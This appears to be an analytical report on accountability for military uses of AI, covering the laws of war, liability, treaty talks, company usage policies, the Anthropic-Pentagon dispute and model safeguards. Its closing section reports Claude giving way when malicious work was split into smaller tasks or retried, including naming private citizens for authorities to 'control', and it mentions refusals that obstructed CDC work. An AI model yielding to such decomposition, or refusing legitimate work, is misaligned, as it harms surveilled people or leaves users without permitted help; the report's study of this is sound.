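That rule is *precautions*, under Article 57, which requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the United States broke this rule in the Minab school strike, even if nobody meant to hit a school. The captain had four hours and a picture, so eight seconds almost certainly falls short. If the target had been a launcher about to fire, eight seconds might have been all that was feasible.

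The captain's best defence would be that someone else had already checked the target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes target selection as a process that narrows a pool of candidates in several stages. If an analyst had compared the record with a new image that morning and confirmed it by mistake, the captain's brief look might be lawful. But if everyone assumed that someone else had checked, nobody verified the target. The model's ranking doesn't count as verification unless the model checked the record against fresh evidence.

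Shoker and Dorsey point out that technology can also make a military's duty to take precautions stricter, by making additional precautions feasible. For example, a force whose system can compare two satellite images in seconds has little excuse for not comparing them.

*Proportionality* matters when the target is military but civilians are nearby. Suppose the building really was a communications centre, with 20 people living upstairs. The attack would be unlawful if the expected civilian harm was excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Courts judge this by what a reasonably well-informed commander would have expected at the time, not by the actual number of deaths. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) examines how AI decision support affects this "reasonable commander" standard. If the model predicted two deaths without an explanation, and the captain accepted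 the figure in eight seconds, she would struggle to show that she had weighed the harm against the advantage. But the rule sets no numerical limit, and reasonable commanders can disagree, so in practice only the clearest cases are ruled unlawful.

### Does the software need a legal review?

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty begins while a state is still studying or developing the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that the duty is one of the few rules of war that also apply in peacetime.

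It is unclear whether a language model that ranks targets falls under Article 36. It isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, and nobody expects a legal review of the maps, radios and spreadsheets that armies also use to plan attacks. But software that determines which buildings an officer sees first can change how a force fights, which is a natural meaning of "method of warfare". The more sensible test is how directly a tool's output leads to an attack. That test would require a review of the captain's ranking tool but not of a program that translates supply forms.

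Buchan argues that a review can help commanders understand how to use AI lawfully, as well as determine whether they may use it at all. A reviewer could approve the captain's tool on condition that nobody strikes a building based on a record more than six months old. That condition would probably have saved the residents, whereas a simple yes or no might not have, because most uses of the tool are lawful.

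The duty to review weapons has several weaknesses. States review their own weapons, and a proposal for an international review body won little support when governments drafted the protocol, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series*. Whether the duty binds states outside the treaty is an open question, according to the Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*. The United States conducts reviews anyway. But reviewers need to know how a product works, and *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) questions whether the Pentagon can get the necessary data about companies' proprietary systems. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models makes review harder, since each new version may behave differently from the one that lawyers examined.

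### The state

A state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do in that role. The Hague Convention of 1907 established this rule, and Article 91 of Additional Protocol I repeats it. If a captain's strike breaches the duty to verify targets, her state owes the victims full reparation, even if nobody proves that she meant any harm. Human Rights Watch says this reparation includes compensation and rehabilitation. The state must also investigate the strike.

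It is harder to say whose act it is when an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target by itself, a question Gaeta examines in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*. The question does not arise in the captain's case because she approved the strike and a pilot dropped the bomb, and both acted for the state.

The residents' families would find it very hard to enforce the state's duty. Foreign courts generally can't hear claims against a state over what its military does in war, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the state consents. The US government is immune in American courts from claims that arise from combat. When no court can hear a claim, the government often decides how much to pay and when, without admitting a breach.

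### The captain and her commander

Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects is a war crime. Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability*, explains that the law almost always defines such crimes by conduct rather than result. An officer who deliberately bombs an apartment block is therefore guilty even if the bomb fails to explode. For the same reason, 20 deaths in an attack don't by themselves make an officer a criminal.

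Her guilt depends on what she knew:

- If she knew that people lived there and approved the strike anyway, she committed a war crime.
- If she saw a note reading "possible civilian use, recheck" and ignored it, she was reckless, meaning that she knew of a serious risk and took it without justification. Human Rights Watch treats recklessness as enough for a war crime, and an international tribunal took that view in a case about the siege of Sarajevo. Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, disputes that such rulings establish it as a general rule. The ICC's own standard normally requires intent and knowledge.
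- If she simply trusted the list, she was careless, which is not a war crime.

The third version is the most likely in a busy headquarters, and the speed of AI makes it more common, because an officer who looks at a file for eight seconds learns almost nothing that a prosecutor could use against her. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only with evidence that she avoided the truth on purpose.

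Armed forces can discipline their members for carelessness. After American forces attacked a medical facility in Afghanistan in October 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime. Joseph Votel, who then headed Central Command, said that people typically reserve the term "war crimes" for intentional acts.

The captain's commander may bear more of the blame, for example if he ordered her to clear 400 targets an hour. *Command responsibility* makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that he knew about or should have known about. But if the captain was merely careless, she committed no crime, and a language model can't commit one. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* describes other ways a commander could be liable, including joint perpetration, instigation, and aiding and abetting. These also require a guilty state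 of mind, but a commander might have one if he knew that his staff were approving targets without reviewing them.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt command responsibility and accessory liability to decision-support systems. They prefer this to strict liability, which would punish people regardless of what they knew. Their approach seems fairer to officers, but it only works if such cases reach judges. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the ICC, so any prosecution of an American officer for a strike in Iran would most likely fall to the American military. Shoker and Dorsey report that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's lawyers during the war.

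### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally blame people for what they can foresee and control. A learning machine may do things that neither its makers nor its users could foresee, so when it causes harm, there may be no one it is fair to blame.

Responsible Statecraft published a version of this argument about AI targeting. A neural network produces a score from hundreds of millions of internal values, and even its developers can't reliably reconstruct why it gave that score. On this view, an officer who approves the score does so without verifying it.

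A captain may be able to check a target even if she can't explain why a model recommended it. For example, she can use a satellite image to find out whether people live in a building without knowing why the model ranked it seventh. If she can't check a target independently, she can decline to approve it. Being unable to explain the model is a bigger problem when its output is the only evidence, as with a score that marks a man as a militant because of his phone calls.

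The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, writing about autonomous weapons, gives a different reply. He argues that human soldiers already make deadly mistakes for which nobody goes to prison, so an accountability gap created by machines should worry us only if it is larger than the existing one. The 2015 strike in Afghanistan supports his first point. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) answers that the existing gap is no reason to accept another. It adds that the comparison is misleading because most militaries are combining people with machines, which makes the accuracy of each hard to separate.

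When AI is used for decision support, the state is responsible for the strike and the captain for her approval, so it is wrong to claim that nobody is responsible. But punishment may well become rarer, because software spreads a decision among the people who maintain the records, configure the ranking, set the pace and approve the strike, and each may have done too little to be criminally liable. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that accountability begins long before a commander authorises force, with matters such as data. A military could act on this by making a named officer responsible for keeping each target record current. In the captain's case, at least one more person would then have had a clear duty and clearly breached it.

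### The companies

The International Criminal Court can try people but not companies. When governments negotiated its statute in 1998, they rejected a French-led proposal to include companies, partly because many countries did not hold companies criminally liable under their own law. Executives can still be guilty of complicity. In 1946 a British military court convicted two executives whose firm had supplied Zyklon B gas to concentration camps, because they knew that the SS was using it to kill people. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq the chemicals it used to make mustard gas.

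An AI company's executive would probably be harder to convict as an accomplice than someone who supplied poison gas to a camp, because the gas had a fairly obvious use and a language model has millions of harmless ones. Prosecutors would first have to prove that someone committed a crime with the model's help. If an officer made a careless mistake that wasn't a crime, the company couldn't be an accomplice. Prosecutors would then have to show that the model contributed substantially to the crime and that an executive knew it would. The ICC's statute goes further and requires that the accomplice acted "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, which a company selling software for money could usually deny.

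The risk would be much greater if a company kept supplying a customer after receiving credible evidence that the customer was using its model to deliberately select apartment blocks as targets. Villanueva makes a similar point about MizarVision, the Chinese company that labels satellite images. Once there are credible reports that soldiers use a product to find targets, it is harder for its maker to treat further publication as ordinary business. Villanueva lists six factors, including the company's knowledge, its ties to a state, and whether it tailored the product to a war. He offers them as a way to apply existing law, and they would suit language models reasonably well.

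This emphasis on knowledge puts a company that monitors its model closely at a disadvantage, because it may learn enough to become liable. A company that supplies a copy for a classified network and does not see how it is used has a better defence.

Attacks on their data centres may be a more immediate danger to companies than prosecution. A company's engineers generally remain civilians, but Villanueva explains that satellite ground stations and data-processing systems can become lawful targets if their use meets the definition in Article 52. The same reasoning would apply to a data centre that runs a targeting model during a war.

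#### Suing for damages

If the residents' families sued the model's maker in an American court, the company could invoke the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). It protects a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. A model retrained to the Pentagon's instructions would fit this defence better than one the company also sells to the public, since the government didn't specify how the public version should behave.

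Contractors have also argued that the government's immunity for combat should protect them. A federal appeals court accepted this in 2009, in a suit against the contractors Titan and CACI over the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. But in 2024, in a separate case, a Virginia jury ordered CACI to pay $42 million to three men who had been held there. A contractor therefore can't count on immunity. The families would still have to prove that the model's answer caused the strike, and the government could withhold the logs as state secrets.

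There is no known judgment holding an AI company liable for a military strike.

### When the user is an armed group

Organised armed groups must also obey the rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality, and their members can commit war crimes. A Boko Haram commander who planned the bombing of a market would be guilty of a war crime whether or not he used a chatbot to plan it. His state of mind would usually be much easier to prove than the captain's, because he meant to hit the market.

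Nigeria belongs to the ICC, so the court could try him. Nigeria could also prosecute him for attacking soldiers, because members of rebel groups lack the legal right to do so that the captain has as a member of a state's armed forces.

When an armed group carries out an attack, there is usually no state to pay the victims. A foreign government is responsible for the attack only if it directed or controlled the operation closely enough. Giving a group weapons or money may break other rules, but it doesn't normally make the sponsor responsible for the group's attacks. Iran's support for the Houthis would therefore not by itself make it responsible for a particular Houthi strike. Article 36 also doesn't oblige a rebel group to review its weapons. If rebels win and form the government, however, the state becomes responsible for their earlier acts.

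An AI company whose model is used by an armed group may be liable under US terrorism and sanctions laws. It is a crime in the United States to knowingly provide services to a designated terrorist organisation. In 2022 the French cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty to conspiring to support Islamic State and another group, and agreed to pay about $778 million. It had knowingly paid both groups so that it could keep a plant in Syria running. A company that sells a subscription to an unknown person in northeast Nigeria generally doesn't know that it is serving such a group, but it would lose that defence if it identified the user as a member and left the account open. Sanctions law is stricter, because the US Treasury can impose civil fines even on companies that did not know they were dealing with a sanctioned group.

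In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sought to hold Twitter, Google and Facebook liable for the attack. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies because they had offered the group the same services as everyone else and were not closely enough connected to the attack. AI companies would rely heavily on this ruling in similar cases. It may protect them less well, since a chatbot writes its own answer to a question about bombs, whereas Twitter carried what other people wrote.

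### What states have agreed by late 2026

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The main negotiations concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there require consensus, so any one country can block them.

Support for a treaty looked strong before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution in October, and that a Peruvian ambassador proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years. Stop Killer Robots reports in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states backed binding rules halfway through the conference.

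The text then grew weaker. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a proposal at about 2 a.m. on Saturday still called for states to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by 3:30 a.m. those words were gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Løvold publishes with Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press report in ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also says the talks ended with an agreement to talk for two more years and no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could look half empty.

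Even the stronger text would probably not have covered the captain, because her software didn't attack anything by itself. A broader UN process does include decision support. The General Assembly arranged informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June, though these can't bind anyone. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), which made recommendations for the exchanges, warned that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and so are testing it on the battlefield.

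The United States and China have a separate understanding. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and China's account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly, as a ban on launching any "major military operation" without a human. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

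The understanding goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the captain's strike would satisfy either of Bessent's versions, because a human took part in it. To prevent a strike like hers, an agreement would have to specify what the human must check and how each side could show that its officers had checked it.

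## What can usage policies and contracts prevent?

A company can forbid lawful uses of its model in its usage policy, which applies to every customer, or in a contract, which can loosen or tighten the policy for one customer. Such terms can keep a company from contributing to work it objects to, but they rarely stop an army from doing the same work with another company's product.

### What the published rules forbid

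The table compares the rules that ordinary customers of seven makers accept. The dates are those of the versions described.

| Maker and rules | Weapons and military use | Surveillance | What governments get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No weapons development; no software for targeting, fire control or engagement | No tracking of people without consent | Contracts with their own limits |
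| OpenAI, October 2025 | No development, purchase or use of weapons | No facial-recognition databases without consent | National security work with OpenAI's approval |
| Google, December 2024 | No general ban on military use; no help for terrorism or illegal acts | No tracking of people without consent | Exceptions where Google thinks the public benefit outweighs the harm |
| Meta, Llama terms | No military use or weapons development | No espionage | An exemption for US security agencies since November 2024, later for some allies |
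| xAI, January 2025 | No weapons of mass destruction; no specific rule on conventional weapons | A general ban on violating privacy | Terms set by contract |
| Microsoft, code of conduct for AI services | No general ban on military use | No persistent tracking of a person without consent | Terms set by contract |
| DeepSeek, licence for its main open models since January 2025 | No limits | No limits | Nothing extra, since there are no limits to lift |

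The rules differ most on conventional weapons. An engineer who asked for help steering an armed drone would clearly break Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Meta's rules. He would have some basis for arguing that xAI's rules allow it, because apart from its ban on weapons of mass destruction, xAI's policy has only a general ban on seriously harming people.

Anthropic's usage policy became much more specific about weapons during 2026. In April, it barred work on "weaponization and delivery processes", according to *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now also names targeting software, weapons mounted on drones, and "retrofitted hardware". ConductAtlas dates the new version to 12 November, two months after Anthropic reported on the Russian drone team and the Yemeni rocket team, so the new wording may well be a response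 to those cases.

A rule against weapons would not have stopped either team, because someone who lies to a company about building a weapon won't mind breaking its rule. The rule does give the company clear grounds for closing the account once it finds out. Meta could not cut off the Chinese military researchers who adapted Llama, because they had their own copy of the model.

Most of the changes since 2024 have loosened the rules for armed forces. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" use in January 2024, and Meta exempted American security agencies that November. The Intercept reports that in 2025 Google reversed its own ban on using its AI for surveillance or for technologies meant mainly to injure people. DeepSeek's 2023 licence ruled out all military use, but its main models since January 2025 carry a standard open-source licence without that rule. In late 2024, Fortune (2024)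 still described much of the US military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests. OpenAI and Meta therefore changed their rules before the large deployments began, probably hoping to win them.

### How the exceptions grew

Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, from 2024, made an exception to the company's usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, such as warning of military activity early enough to give diplomats time to prevent it. The company's ban on designing or using weapons still applied to those agencies.

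By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon users also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month later, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported every lawful national security use except mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

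Anthropic's public usage policy is a poor guide to what armed forces may do. It forbids targeting software and "battlefield management", so a private customer who used Claude as officers reportedly used it in Maven could lose their account. But the policy also lets Anthropic set different limits in government contracts if it judges the safeguards adequate, and most of those contracts are unpublished.

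Governments have decent reasons for wanting their own usage terms. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Rules written for anonymous users can obstruct an agency whose job is to study dangerous diseases. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relays a report of a more contentious complaint, that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's limits on surveillance.

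### Anthropic and the Pentagon

At first the Pentagon didn't treat Anthropic's two limits as a danger. Both were already in force when it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it awarded the company a two-year agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all AI suppliers by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

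Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, traded emails and draft clauses from December to March. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", according to the undisputed account of an Anthropic executive who was there. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to it.

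Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted that no one doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

#### Did the use in Iran break the ban or the limits?

The Iran war began the following morning, with Claude still running in Maven. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's forbade this, though it looks awkward given the insults in both. Trump had given the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, and Hegseth had told Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Many outlets, including The Intercept, nevertheless described Claude as being used "despite" Hegseth's ban.

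The reported uses did not require anyone to break Anthropic's two limits either. According to press accounts, Claude helped suggest and rank targets, and Central Command says that people made the final decisions. A system that works this way is not a fully autonomous weapon, and gathering intelligence on Iran is not mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic never asked the Pentagon not to use Claude for targeting that a human approves.

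The Pentagon's paperwork supports this reading. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complains that Anthropic had questioned the use of its technology in an earlier operation, and he calls that use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. If Claude had put the Minab school on a target list and an officer had approved the strike, the strike would have complied with both limits Anthropic fought for.

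#### Two designations, two rulings

On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains, the laws have different review procedures, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Michael was still negotiating, and on 4 March, two days after his memo called the company an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei: "I think we are very close here."

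The district court in California was the first to reach a final decision, with Judge Rita Lin ruling for Anthropic on most of its claims. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's opinion in detail.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
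|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term |
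| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Urgency justified hearing Anthropic afterwards |
| Result | Against the designation, Hegseth's wider boycott and the bans at eight other agencies | The designation stands |

The rulings conflict mainly on free speech and fair procedure, where the judges considered much the same events and reached opposite conclusions. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, whose definition is narrower.

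Lin and the appeals judges also saw the technical risk differently. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but during the California case it narrowed this to a concern that the company could tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out that cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new version before anyone uses it. The appeals judges were more worried about updates, because the military can't keep using models "trapped in amber". Testing would probably catch a model that refused to discuss air strikes, but it might miss one that had become slightly worse at planning them.

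In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought that Congress had meant to cover deceptive acts, and that openly enforcing a contract was not deceptive. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that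 favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a defence secretary's budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If suppliers of maps, fuel and radios each set their own conditions, commanders could not be sure how they were allowed to use their equipment. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

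Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander would have good reason to object to making that call while missiles were in flight. But the limit was a written rule that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, so the commander could have used Claude first and dealt with any legal dispute later.

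Anthropic argues first from its knowledge of the product, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Similarly, an engineer who thinks a bridge will fail under a tank should say so, and may refuse to certify it, even if the army has the legal right to drive across. Anthropic's lawyer also told the appeals judges that a government that dislikes the terms can decline to buy the model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Retired senior officers and employees of rivals OpenAI and Google were among those who filed briefs supporting the company.

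This argument works much better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Whether a model can safely choose targets alone is partly an engineering question, and its maker has better evidence on it than almost anyone. But legislators should decide how much the government may learn about Americans by analysing their data in bulk. Amodei answers that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. He is probably right, which is a good reason for Congress to change the law. It also entitles a company to keep out of such work, but not to settle the question for everyone else.

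Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in either, and he called such surveillance illegal, WFMD reports. If that is true, the two limits wouldn't have stopped the military from doing anything it wanted to do, and the dispute was over who gets to set them. Writing the limits into a contract could still have bound the next defence secretary, which a spokesman's statement doesn't do.

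Both sides can be right up to a point, since the government may decline to buy a product that comes with conditions and a company may decline to sell it without them. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier but rejected the punishment of Anthropic. Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, whereas the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. That difference is likely to matter more to the next company considering a refusal than any theory about who should decide.

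### What the other companies signed

The contracts that The Intercept obtained show that all four companies agreed in July 2025 to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join its war games and forecast the dangers of their own products. The Pentagon could in turn brief them on its missions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that it is a conflict of interest for companies to report the risks of what they sell. Independent tests would be better, but only the companies can tell the Pentagon certain things about their unreleased models.

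All four contracts also list "autonomous systems" among the areas the models should help with. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, says this casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI claim to maintain. It is weak evidence for that, because the phrase also covers self-driving supply trucks. It is stronger evidence that the companies were willing to work close to those limits.

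OpenAI reached its agreement on classified use on 27 February, the day of the ban on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". A spokesman told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The agreement thus appears to include both of the limits that led to Anthropic's ban, plus a third.

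The contract sets these limits but also allows "all lawful purposes". Either the limits cover only what law or Pentagon policy already forbids, in which case they add little, or they go further than the law, which would mean that the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic. Amodei clearly believed the first. In a leaked memo to his staff, he called the safety arrangements "safety theater", though he had reason to be critical, since OpenAI had taken the Pentagon as a customer from Anthropic that day.

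OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. This could give the contract's limits some force, because the engineers may see how officers use the model, which Anthropic could not. But they are there to help the military, and secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell about misuse.

The Intercept found no section on oversight in the documents it received for Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements on classified use, where such a section would most likely appear. Google's agreement reportedly gives it no veto over the government's lawful decisions. If so, any limits in the agreement are only statements of what Google hopes the government will do. Google could complain about a lawful strike that its model helped to plan, but the contract would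 give it no way to prevent similar strikes.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a wider set of deals for its classified networks. DW counted seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle and quotes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". One of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. Outsiders can't tell whether this requirement is a real limit without knowing which situations it covers.

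### What makes a term bite?

A policy or contract term is more likely to change a customer's behavior if it is clearly worded, the company can see how the customer uses the model and can withdraw it, and the customer has no ready substitute.

The wording of a policy or contract can make a restriction ineffective even if everyone complies. "No use in autonomous weapons where the law requires human control" sounds almost as firm as "no use in autonomous weapons", but it forbids nothing that the law allows. Even the broader ban needs to define "autonomous weapons". If an officer approves an area and a time, and a drone then picks out vehicles within them, one lawyer would call the drone fully autonomous and another would say that a human had authorised the attack.

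The weakest point in enforcing these policies and contracts is usually the company's limited view of how its model is used. The government version of Claude gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the system could not block requests. If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, the company would most likely have learned about it from press reports. The Brennan Center for Justice writes that whether the military's use of these systems follows the laws of war is often hidden from Congress and the public.

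In February, Anthropic offered the reassurance that, to the best of its knowledge, the two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. This also means there is no known case of the limits preventing anything. Anthropic could see so little of how its models were used that it could not have known about every breach.

Whether a company can withdraw its model depends on who runs the servers. Anthropic could not shut down the copies of Claude on the military's networks, so its only real threat was to withhold later versions. That threat would grow as the installed copies became outdated, and the appeals court gave much the same reason for letting the Pentagon exclude the company.

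Anthropic's bargaining position was strongest in February 2026, when Claude was the only leading model on the classified networks. It still lost, because the Pentagon was willing to replace Claude. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Claude. On 11 September, Vincent reported that the last classified work was due to move off Claude by October. Anthropic's refusal had a practical effect, since it caused the military several months of work. But by May eight other companies had agreed to supply those networks, so the next refusal will cause far less disruption.

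#### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft enforced its terms against a military during a war, which makes the case the best test of these conditions. It withdrew services from Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit that intercepts communications and had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure.

Microsoft's terms bar using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and a system built to store a whole population's calls fits that description with little room for dispute.

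Microsoft could see little of how its services were being used. Its review in May had found nothing wrong, and it acted only after The Guardian's reporting in August. The company said it had not read the customer's files and had relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the unit used and where. Those records existed before the articles appeared, but Microsoft needed journalists with sources inside the unit to tell it what to look for.

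Microsoft could disable the unit's accounts without asking anyone because the data and the AI services were on its own servers. Anthropic could not have done this in Maven. Microsoft kept its other business with Israel's military, and Israel did not try to drive it out of the market.

But according to The Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision ended the company's part in the surveillance and inconvenienced the unit, but there is no evidence that it ended the surveillance itself.

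The case is also easier than most, because storing millions of calls leaves a large and lasting trace. Ranking forty radar sites with a language model takes about as much computing as summarising a long report, and business records would not show which task the model had performed. Someone would have to read the requests to enforce a term about targeting.

A contract could have an inspector with a security clearance, rather than the company, check a sample of the logs and report breaches to both sides and to a committee of Congress. The company would then learn whether the military was following the contract without seeing classified information. But the Pentagon would have little reason to agree to this with one supplier while eight others ask for less.

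Congress could deal with substitutes more directly by legislating a limit. A statute barring the Pentagon from letting any AI system attack people without human approval would apply to Claude, Grok and a downloaded open-weight model alike, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers. It would also address the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives, because elected legislators would have set the limit.

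## What can safeguards and monitoring prevent?

When a model runs on its maker's own servers, the maker can enforce its rules by training the model to refuse requests, blocking answers, checking where customers connect from, reading a suspicious account's history, closing the account and warning others. These measures stop a lot of crude misuse, and they have cut several weapons teams off from Claude. They work less well against people who hide what they are doing, and they do almost nothing about copies of a model that run outside the maker's control.

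### Training the model to refuse

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, mostly by rewarding refusals of dangerous questions and helpful answers to ordinary ones. This safeguard is present wherever the model runs, including on a classified network, and doesn't require anyone to read the conversation. But the model usually has only the conversation to go on, so it can't check, for example, whether someone asking about a warhead is a museum curator.

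Models refuse most openly harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine in ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but was less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on people who might cause unrest, but when the user tried again, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In the case about recruiting informants in Syria, Claude declined to help with covert interrogation but drafted the recruiter's messages in the local dialect.

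#### Marking targets for a drone

In November 2026, the independent tester Vals AI examined refusals in military work across 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

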